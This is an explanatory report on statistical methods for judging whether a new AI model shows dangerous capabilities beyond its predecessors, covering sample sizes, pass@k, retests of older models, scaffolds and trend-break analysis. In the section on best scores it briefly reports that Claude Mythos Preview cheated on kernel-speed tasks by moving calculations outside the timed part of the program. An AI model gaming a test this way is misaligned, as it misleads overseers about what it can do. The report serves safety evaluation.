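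1. Equally capable models should each be the only one to succeed on 10% of exercises. The variance per exercise is therefore 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and the standard error is √(0.20 / *n*).
2. To pass, the new model's measured advantage plus 1.645 standard errors must be below 0.02. The figure 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% limit.
3. For equally capable models to pass 80% of the time, the highest passing result must be 0.842 standard errors above zero. So 0.02 must equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors.
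4. The standard error must therefore be 0.02 / 2.487 = 0.00804, and *n* = 0.20 / 0.00804², or about 3,100 exercises.

The 300-exercise comparison fails because its upper limit is 4.0 + 1.645 × 2.6, or about 8 points, well above the margin of 2. Even two equally capable models would pass only about one time in five with only 300 exercises.

Singh uses the same formula to plan tests of whether compressed models match their originals. In the public results Singh collected, a compressed model and its original typically disagreed on 12% of questions. Two generations of a model are likely to disagree more often, so assuming 20% is not especially pessimistic.

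Real test sets for dangerous capabilities are much smaller than 3,100 tasks. CAISI's hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 challenges. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that FrontierCyber has 226. The table applies the same formula to these and other sets, again assuming 20% disagreement and one attempt per task.

| Test set | Subject | Tasks | Smallest margin it can support |
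|---|---|---|---|
| World Class Bio | Rare expert biology | 96 | 11.3 points |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real software and hardware | 226 | 7.4 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 285 | 6.6 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 322 | 6.2 points |
| DualChem | Chemistry with harmful uses | 600 | 4.5 points |

All five sets together contain 1,529 tasks, about half the number required, and a combined score for virology and hacking wouldn't measure either risk.

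If half of the 20% disagreement came from luck, averaging ten attempts per exercise would reduce the number of exercises needed from about 3,100 to 1,700. Doubling the margin instead would cut the number to a quarter. If the new model's true score were 3 points below the reference's, about 500 exercises would be enough to rule out a 2-point advantage.

A wide margin matters less for a model far below every capability threshold because, as the Forum notes, even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Near a threshold, a gain of six points could matter, so the developer has little reason to skip deeper testing if a test can't rule out that gain.

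### Look beneath the total

A total score can hide a new capability because gains on one kind of task can cancel losses on another. The 300 exercises might break down like this:

| Type of exercise | Exercises | Reference solved | New model solved | Only new model solved | Only reference solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 100 | 80 | 78 | 6 | 8 |
| Cryptography | 80 | 52 | 49 | 7 | 10 |
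| Reverse engineering | 100 | 54 | 57 | 9 | 6 |
| Device firmware | 20 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 186 | 198 | 36 | 24 |

The new model's overall gain over the reference comes entirely from exercises on firmware (the software built into devices), none of which the reference solved. The new model solved two fewer of the other exercises than the reference did. If it had solved 12 fewer of those than it did, the two models' totals would have been identical, but the firmware result would have been just as important.

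Chance is a poor explanation for the firmware result. If the two models were equally good at firmware, each of the 14 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all 14 would favour the new model in about one test in 16,000. Allowing for the four types of exercise raises that to about one in 4,000. Testers need to choose the types before seeing the results, because regrouping the exercises afterwards can make almost any gain look like a new capability.

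The reference model may have the capability even though it failed all 20 firmware exercises, since a model with a 10% chance of solving each one would fail them all about 12% of the time. The comparison is still useful because it produces a list of the 36 exercises that only the new model solved. Testers can give these to the reference again, starting with the 14 on firmware. Many of the other 22 may be down to luck, since the reference solved 24 exercises that the new model didn't.

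In Singh's data, equal scores often concealed such changes. A compressed model scored exactly the same as its original in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of them the two models differed in which questions they got right.

Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and reported the results by type of task. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 31 even without pairing the results by challenge, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gains were uneven in a separate set of 22 smaller tasks, where average success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100% but success at evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

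Irregular also grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest difficulty category. Since Sol did slightly better on challenges that were supposed to be harder, the predictions may not match how difficult the challenges are for models. A list of the challenges that only Astra solved would be better evidence of whether it had gained a new capability.

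The most promising evidence of a new capability came from a set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before. This evidence comes from only one scenario, and the comparison leaves out other developers' models.

A breakdown of benchmark results cannot reveal an ability that none of the tasks require. This is why the Forum warns that computer use may need separate assessment even when the new model's benchmark scores are lower. The Forum recommends that subject experts consider which obstacles to causing harm such an ability might remove. Testers would then need to devise tasks that require computer use and run both models on them.

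## Check whether an earlier model could already do it

Retesting the reference model with more help is the most direct way to find out whether the 14 firmware exercises that only the new model solved show a new capability. Testers can give the reference model more attempts, better tools, more computing time, hints or some fine-tuning. If it then solves the exercises, analysing firmware was a known capability.

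If testers spent three weeks adjusting prompts and tools for the new model, an afternoon with the old one proves little.

### What each kind of help can show

| Help | What success shows | When it no longer counts |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The model could already do the task, but rarely | A guess can pass the check |
| More computing time | A limit was cutting the model off | No user would pay for that much |
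| Better tools or scaffold | The model lacked equipment, not ability | The tool solves the task itself |
| Hints | The model can do whatever the hint leaves undone | The hint contains the hard step |
| Fine-tuning | A little training is enough to bring the skill out | The training examples teach the task |

Computing time matters because current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that reaches its length limit before answering scores zero. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gave a small model and a further-trained version of it the same 1,000 problems. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the original's answers but only 12% of the newer version's, and the newer version led by 19 points. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, few answers from either model were cut off, and the lead shrank to 8 points. A tester who used only the shorter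 limit would have credited the newer version with more than twice its real gain.

Formatting can handicap an older model in the same way. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that a base model often solved puzzles but wrote the answers in a format the checking program rejected, for instance with spaces between the letters of a palindrome. A newer version, trained on those puzzles, generally used the expected format. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and loosened the checks before comparing the models.

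Some tasks take several steps, and a model that is allowed too few will fail however many attempts it gets. For example, a model with a search tool can't find the nationality of a film's director in one search if it first has to look up who the director is. Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore measure success against both the number of attempts and the number of tool-using steps in each (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026). An older model that fails 1,000 times with one search per attempt might succeed on its first attempt with two searches.

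Hints are the hardest kind of help to judge. Suppose a device's firmware contains 1,000 functions (separate pieces of code) and one of them has a flaw that an attacker could use. If testers show the older model only that function, they have done the searching for it. Success shows that the model can recognise the flaw, not that it can find it. A user could make up the difference by submitting all 1,000 functions one at a time, but only if the model raises few false alarms. If it wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound functions, the user gets about 50 false reports along with the real one. A fair retest therefore has to include sound functions. (The same problem arises with small models that reproduced some of the findings of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026.)

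Testers can also give the hint to a model they know is too weak for the task. If the weak model succeeds too, the hint supplied most of the solution.

Fine-tuning the earlier model is a fair way to remove refusals or teach it the expected format, unless the training examples are the new model's own solutions to similar tasks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained version solved clearly more problems, however many attempts both models had. This kind of training, called distillation, seems to add abilities, so an older model that succeeds after distillation from its successor may have learned the skill during that training.

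Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. When Zhai and colleagues trained a model on 200 expert examples of searching, the number of two-step questions it could solve fell from 77 to 73 out of 100. Testers should therefore retest the untuned version too.

### Count successes over many attempts

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving an exercise on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

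pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Testers don't know *p*. They could make exactly *k* attempts and record whether any succeeded, but the result for each exercise would be all or nothing and could easily change on a rerun. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

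Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed and testers want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts from 10, and 56 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula would give 67%. The second formula is unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions of the test. Estimates from the first formula are too low on average.

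Suppose the older model solves a firmware exercise in 2% of attempts and the new model solves it in 90%. The older model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The new model's gain is in reliability, since it needs about one attempt per success and the older model needs about 50.

Testers have to do this calculation for each exercise and then average the results. A model that succeeds 2% of the time on each of ten exercises has an average pass@100 of 87%. If it succeeds 20% of the time on one exercise and never on the other nine, its average success rate is still 2%, but its average pass@100 is only 10%.

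### What a run of failures proves

If the older model fails all 100 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The testers find this limit by asking which rate would produce 100 straight failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 2.95%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

Spreading attempts over many exercises lowers the upper limit on the average success rate, but not the limit for each exercise. If the older model makes 100 attempts at each of the 20 firmware exercises and fails all 2,000, its average success rate is probably below 0.15%. It could still have a 3% success rate on one exercise and zero on the other 19.

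No number of failures brings the limit on a model's success rate down to zero. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so a correct answer has some chance of appearing, however small. When testers say that a model "could not" do a task, they have to mean that its success rate was below a stated level.

With more attempts, a model is also more likely to answer correctly by luck. If it guesses on a question with four options, it will be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems in one test. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. On a harder competition, this was true for 5 out of 6 problems. The check needs human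 readers, so it is practical only for a sample.

A high pass@k is also less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt worked. A person breaking into a computer usually knows when an attempt has worked, but someone with 100 proposed chemical syntheses, one of them correct, has to try them or find an expert.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers have used pass@k to argue about whether reinforcement learning, which developers rely on heavily to improve their models, adds new capabilities. In the form they dispute, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. If this can only raise the success rate on problems the model already solved sometimes, a release that adds only this training has no new capabilities, and testers could expect the earlier model to do everything the new one does, though less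 often.

Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning methods do little more than make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. They compared base models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of competition mathematics problems, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt but lowered it from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

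Liu, Diao and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after training for longer on a wider range of tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, people who hold this view believe that base models catch up only in specialised fields where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot elsewhere.

*The Invisible Leash?*, a later paper by Wu and four of the *ProRL* researchers, tested ProRL's own models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but never solved 175 that the base model did. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried. So longer training did make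 some new tasks solvable, though the second model lost more questions than it gained.

Yang objects to the statistics on both sides. When two pass@k curves cross, the crossing often depends on a few problems, even if the graph looks convincing. Yang retested four of the pairs of models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four pairs of curves crossed, but chance could explain three of the crossings, and the fourth was borderline. Yang then gave other models 1,060 fresh competition problems, with room for long answers. ProRL scored 11.4 points higher than its base model with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points lower with 128, and this reversal was too consistent to be chance. A second small model showed the same pattern, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

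Yang also traced where the losses came from. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On problems like the second, trained models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Most of these failures persisted even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution as a starting point. A new model can therefore lose individual abilities while its average score rises, and a retest limited to problems the new model solved won't reveal this.

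| Source | Model and task | Change with one attempt | Change with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | +18.1 points | −5.2 points at 256 |
| Wu and colleagues | ProRL, hard graph colouring | +84 points | None at 2,048 |
| Wu and colleagues | ProRL, counting animals' legs | +24 points | −10 points at 1,024 |
| Yang | ProRL, fresh competition problems | +11.4 points | −2.1 points at 128 |
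| Yang | AceReason-7B, the same problems | +5.3 points | +0.8 points at 128 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Search agent, two-step questions | About none | +4 points at 64 |

Zhai and colleagues' result stands out because the gain appeared only with many attempts. After reinforcement learning, their search agent solved five two-step questions that the base model missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities when a task requires the model to combine information from several steps. But the numbers are small. If both models were equally good, a split of at least five to one in the trained model's favour would occur about one time in nine. A base model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt would also miss it in all 64 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

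*KARL* (2026) reports a similar advantage for another search agent, whose best result from two attempts beat its base model's best from 16. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't do the tasks, because a model with a 4% success rate fails all 16 about half the time.

A better objection to Yue and colleagues is that they rely on totals. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), too much training on problems a model already solves lowers its total pass@256, even if it has learned to solve others. During training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Part of that gain could be luck, since a model with a success rate of about 1% can fail 256 times in a row, and the base model might solve some of these problems if it tried again. But the objection seems right, because a total can hide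 a gain on one kind of task, as it did with the firmware exercises.

The order of training stages may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at different points in one model's development. Success rates with one attempt and with 32 attempts both rose when reinforcement learning came directly after pre-training. When it followed fine-tuning on example solutions, the one-attempt rate rose but the 32-attempt rate fell.

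*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers a possible reconciliation. It argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model better at the simple steps in a hard task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so most testers would record that it never succeeds. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. At any realistic number of attempts, the whole task is then a new capability, even though every step was a known one.

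*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a developer that cancelled a long training run because of this kind of evidence. Its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and its trained model solved 19, none of them among the 10 that the base model had failed. The developer accepts that 30 problems are too few to settle the general question, and it hadn't tried ProRL's method.

A safety tester should be cautious about generalising from these experiments. Most used small models and problems with one checkable answer, and even then the results varied with the model, the task and the training method. The experiments make it likely that an older model can do much of what its successor does, which is a good reason to retest the older model but not a substitute for doing so.

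### Separate the model from its scaffold

When a new model arrives with a new scaffold, testers can separate their effects by running the new model and an earlier one with both the new scaffold and the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores for three of the four combinations. The task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip, and the score is the best speed-up a model achieves.

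| | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (older) | 190× | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer) | 399× | Not reported |

Anthropic treats a 200× speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of work and a 300× speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. Mythos Preview's advance looks large only in the left-hand column, where Opus 4.6 fell just short of the eight-hour mark and Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 also passed the 40-hour mark, by a slightly wider margin than Mythos Preview. Reaching 399× on this task was therefore a known capability, as long as the scaffold didn't contain the clever part of the solution. If the scaffold mainly makes more attempts and keeps the fastest, the comparison is another case of pass@k.

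The missing figure, Mythos Preview's score with the experimental scaffold, would show whether the two improvements add to each other. The experimental scaffold multiplied Opus 4.6's score by 2.25, and the change of model multiplied the standard score by 2.1. If the improvements are independent, Mythos Preview should reach about 900× with the experimental scaffold. A score near 430× would mean either that the scaffold supplies something Mythos Preview has already learned or that the chip can't run the task much faster. A score of 900× would be much more interesting, because Opus 4.6 scored far below that with either scaffold. The three published figures show that Opus 4.6 could already match Mythos Preview's standard score, but they don't rule out that Mythos Preview can do something new on this task.

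Best scores are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5, which came before Opus 4.6, scored 252× with the standard scaffold. Unless Anthropic's models became worse at this task and then much better, luck explains part of the difference between 252× and 190×, and the gap between 427× and 399× means very little. If nine runs in ten reach about 190× and one in ten finds a trick worth 400×, the best score will be 400× in 41% of five-run tests and 88% of 20-run tests, so two identical models could get very different best scores if one had more runs.

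A best score can show that an older model can reach a certain level, since one genuine run is enough. But it is a poor way to rank two models. To rank them, testers need the same number of runs for each model, along with the median and spread of the scores.

A best score can also come from a single run in which the model cheated. On two other tasks in the same set, Mythos Preview found ways to cheat, such as moving calculations outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded runs that failed its checks, and people reviewed every top score. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million, so it reran Opus 4.6 and updated the figures. Without the rerun, any drop the bug caused in the older model's scores would have looked like progress by the newer one.

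### Decide when to stop

Testers can always try another scaffold on the older model, so they need to decide in advance how much effort to put into it. A sensible limit is what a realistic user could spend. If bringing out an ability would cost more than anyone would pay, the ability adds little to the older model's risk, and a new model that makes it cheap changes the risk.

Suppose testers are worried about a lone hacker with $1,000, and each attempt at a firmware exercise costs $5, so the hacker can afford 200 attempts. If the older model fails all 200 attempts in testing, this shows only that one such hacker would have failed. The model's success rate could still be about 1.5%, in which case another hacker with the same budget would have a 95% chance of succeeding.

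To be 95% confident that the hacker's chance of success is below some limit *x*, testers need a run of failures longer than the hacker's budget by this factor:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *x*)

For a limit of 10%, the factor is 28, so the testers need about 5,700 failed attempts, which cost $28,000. For a limit of 50%, about 860 are enough. If the testers care about firmware in general rather than one device, they can divide the 5,700 attempts among the 20 exercises, at 285 each.

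A workable rule has four parts:

1. Before the retest, name the user and estimate the budget. Include the tools, hints and fine-tuning that this user could get without the new model. Fine-tuning belongs on the list if the older model's trained network is available for download or its developer sells fine-tuning.
2. Give the older model the new model's scaffold and length limits, and remove refusals and formatting problems before counting any failures.
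3. Stop early if the older model succeeds on two different exercises and an expert who reads the transcripts finds no lucky guess, leaked answer or cheating. The capability is known, and the testers record how often the model succeeded.
4. Otherwise, stop when the run of failures is long enough for the chosen limit. The capability is new relative to that model and that budget. If the testers run out of money first, the question remains open, and they shouldn't record the capability as known.

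Requiring two successes is a judgement call. One success could come from luck or a fault in the checking program, while waiting for ten would waste money on a question the testers have already answered.

The budget should be larger where a single success anywhere would do serious harm. A thousand hackers with 200 attempts each have 200,000 in total, so at a success rate of one in 50,000, at least one of them would probably succeed. No tester could rule out a rate that low by running the older model, because meeting the 10% limit would take about 28 times as many attempts as the hackers have in total. If the cost of an attempt falls from $5 to $1, the lone hacker can afford 1,000 attempts, and a retest designed around 200 no longer supports the same conclusion.

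## Check whether a jump departs from the trend

A retest can show that one earlier model could already do a task. Testers can also use the results of all the earlier models to estimate how good the next one should have been. If models have gained about one point a month on some scale, and the latest scores eight points higher than a model released two months earlier, either the model or the measurement is unusual.

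### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they looked for tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers could forecast how well a larger model would predict text overall, but not which abilities it would have. If so, developers can't know everything they should test for until the model exists.

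Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model scores only if it gets every digit of a long sum right. Its chance of getting each digit right may rise steadily with size, while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Most of the curves were smooth when the scoring gave credit for nearly right answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

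Du and colleagues tested the scoring explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored saved versions of models from different points in training on two multiple-choice exams, using plain accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. All three improved abruptly once the model's pre-training loss (its error at predicting text) fell below a certain level, so Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability by loss rather than model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also describes another criticism, that larger models may simply be better at learning from examples in the prompt. Testers can check for this by running both models with and without the examples.

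Later work suggests that whether a model learns a skill also depends on luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training small models repeatedly on tasks such as addition, changing only the random starting point. The runs fell into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the gap between them remained under a continuous score. Suppose one run in ten learns a skill at a smaller size and six in ten learn it at a larger size. The average rises smoothly, but a developer that trains one model of each size has a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) of getting a small model without the skill and a large one with it.

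*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reanalysis of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the 12 broad benchmarks showed a sharp transition, though a total score can hide one.

Scoring seems to explain many of the reported jumps, though probably not all of them. The dispute is mostly about what happens as models of similar design grow or train for longer, whereas a tester compares successive releases, which can also differ in their data, training methods and tools. Even if abilities always grew smoothly with size, a new release could still be far ahead of the last one.

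### How small gains at each step add up

All-or-nothing scoring has its largest effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model succeeds at each one with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attempt. The model completes at least *k* steps with probability *p*ᵏ, and adding these probabilities for every step gives the average number it completes:

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

average steps completed = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ) / (1 − *p*)

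For a task with 32 steps:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

Between the first row and the last, the average number of steps less than triples, but the chance of finishing rises fifteenfold. If testers gave the weakest model ten attempts, all ten would fail about 70% of the time. Testers might conclude that the strongest model had a new capability, when it was only more reliable at each step.

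The last model still poses a real danger, so testers should report both the number of steps completed, which shows how the model improved, and the completion rate, which shows what a user can now do with it. Anthropic describes a 23-step simulated attack that no model has finished. The model that got furthest in a single run completed fewer steps on average than two others.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. Real tasks break these assumptions in several ways:

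- One step may be much harder than the rest. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at 31 steps and 5% of the time at the other finishes about 4% of attempts, almost the same as the weakest model in the table. If its successor masters the hard step, the completion rate jumps to 72%. If the older model could never do that step at all, its successor has a new capability.
- Some attempts may go well throughout, perhaps because the model understood the task at the outset. If half of all attempts succeed at every step and the other half have a 90% chance at each, the average is 95% but the completion rate is 52%, not 19%.
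- A model may be able to retry. With two independent tries at each step, a 90% success rate becomes 99%, and the completion rate rises from 3% to 72%. A better scaffold could produce this gain without any change to the model.
- An early mistake can make later steps harder, which lowers the completion rate below the formula's prediction.

Testers can check the assumption by recording the step where each attempt stops. If the assumption holds, about the same share of the attempts that reach each step should stop there. If most attempts end at step 14, the average success rate means little, and the testers should run step 14 on its own with both models.

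### One scale for many benchmarks

To judge whether a model's overall capability is ahead of the trend, testers need a scale that covers several years, and a single benchmark usually saturates sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

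The method is a form of item response theory, a statistical technique that places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on the same scale. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

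Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks. An old model with an ability of 130 scores 50% on the first, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130. A later model scores 88% on the first benchmark, which puts its ability at about 150. It scores 12% on the second, so the second benchmark's difficulty is about 170. If a third model scores 50% on the second benchmark, its ability is also about 170. That is about 40 points above the old model's ability, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, using whatever scores are available.

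The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Since then, the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training, according to Epoch AI.

Rates of improvement measured over short periods can vary widely. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a pace of about 23 points a year. The next model to set a record, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.6 in March 2025, a pace of about 7 points a year. A tester who compared only the latest two models would have seen progress speed up in December and slow down in March, though a straight line of 14 points a year fits the longer series.

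### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic applied a version of this index to Claude Mythos Preview. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it describes as two years' progress in one, so it wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before. Anthropic carried out the test as follows:

1. It combined scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of data, so the resulting scores aren't comparable with the public ECI.
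2. It kept only frontier models, meaning those that set a new high among Anthropic's own models, and used each one's best-scoring settings.
3. It chose an earlier model as the breakpoint, fitted one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace.
4. It repeated the calculation with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint.
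5. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars. It also tried leaving out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models.
6. It repeated the fit as of each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. This is called a walk-forward check.

The pace after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the pace before it, depending on which model was used as the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's chart, reports that the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, and from 15.5 to 28.8 with the breakpoint one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. The range includes values above and below the doubling that Anthropic was looking for.

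Most of that range comes from how much time the testers spread the jump over. Suppose the old pace is 13.6 points a year and the new model is 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the later segment lasts two months, the new pace is about 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old one. If it lasts six months, the new pace is 25 points a year, or 1.9 times the old one. The jump is the same in both cases, so its size in points is more informative than the ratio.

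The date assigned to a model also affects how far its score is above the trend line. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared. Because the trend rises 13.6 points a year, using the earlier date would put the model's score another 1.6 points above the line.

Refitting on 80% of the benchmarks shows how much the result depends on any one group of them, but the error bars are probably too narrow. The refits share most of their data, so they vary less than fits to fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread between random 80% samples is only half the usual standard error. If the index behaves similarly, its error bars should be about twice as wide. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a lower limit 2.7 points below that. Doubling that distance gives 5.4 points, which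 is nearly as large as the 5.8-point jump.

The walk-forward check is Anthropic's most useful precaution, since a new model may look exceptional at release only because developers tested it on different benchmarks from its predecessors. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had each looked like a break in the trend when they came out, another apparent break would mean little. Anthropic describes the check in the card but gives no figures from it.

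### What Anthropic thinks caused the bend

The slope ratio can show that models improved faster, but not why. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers have to take the claim on trust.

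The bend also reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, which is a good reason not to credit that model with the bend. Earlier models may have contributed to the work, but the threshold concerns what the new model will do next.

Anthropic's third reason is that a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress less than doubled in speed. It estimated that doubling the speed would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If that means a 40-fold productivity gain, and progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 30%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports that METR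 later suspected staff had overestimated the fourfold gain.

Several employees reported that Mythos Preview made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

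The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, so the conclusion depends heavily on material that outsiders can't inspect. Even complete evidence about the cause wouldn't show which tasks the model could now do.

### What later models showed

One score above a trend line could reflect a permanent acceleration, a one-off step up, or a measurement error. It can still show that the model is further from the line than the usual scatter. Suppose eight earlier models, released at equal intervals, typically lie about one point from their trend line. The 95% range for the next model extends about 3 points either side of the line, so a score 5.8 points above it would be surprising and a score 1 point above it would not. This calculation leaves out the error in the new model's own score.

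Telling a step from an acceleration requires results from more models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic put that model about 1.0 point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead of it. The table shows these and later results. Each score comes from that model's system card, except Mythos Preview's, which comes from a later card.

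| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's index (95% interval) | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | April | – | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | May | – | On trend |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above, by a similar amount to Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above, like the Mythos models |
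| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Above, by a similar amount |

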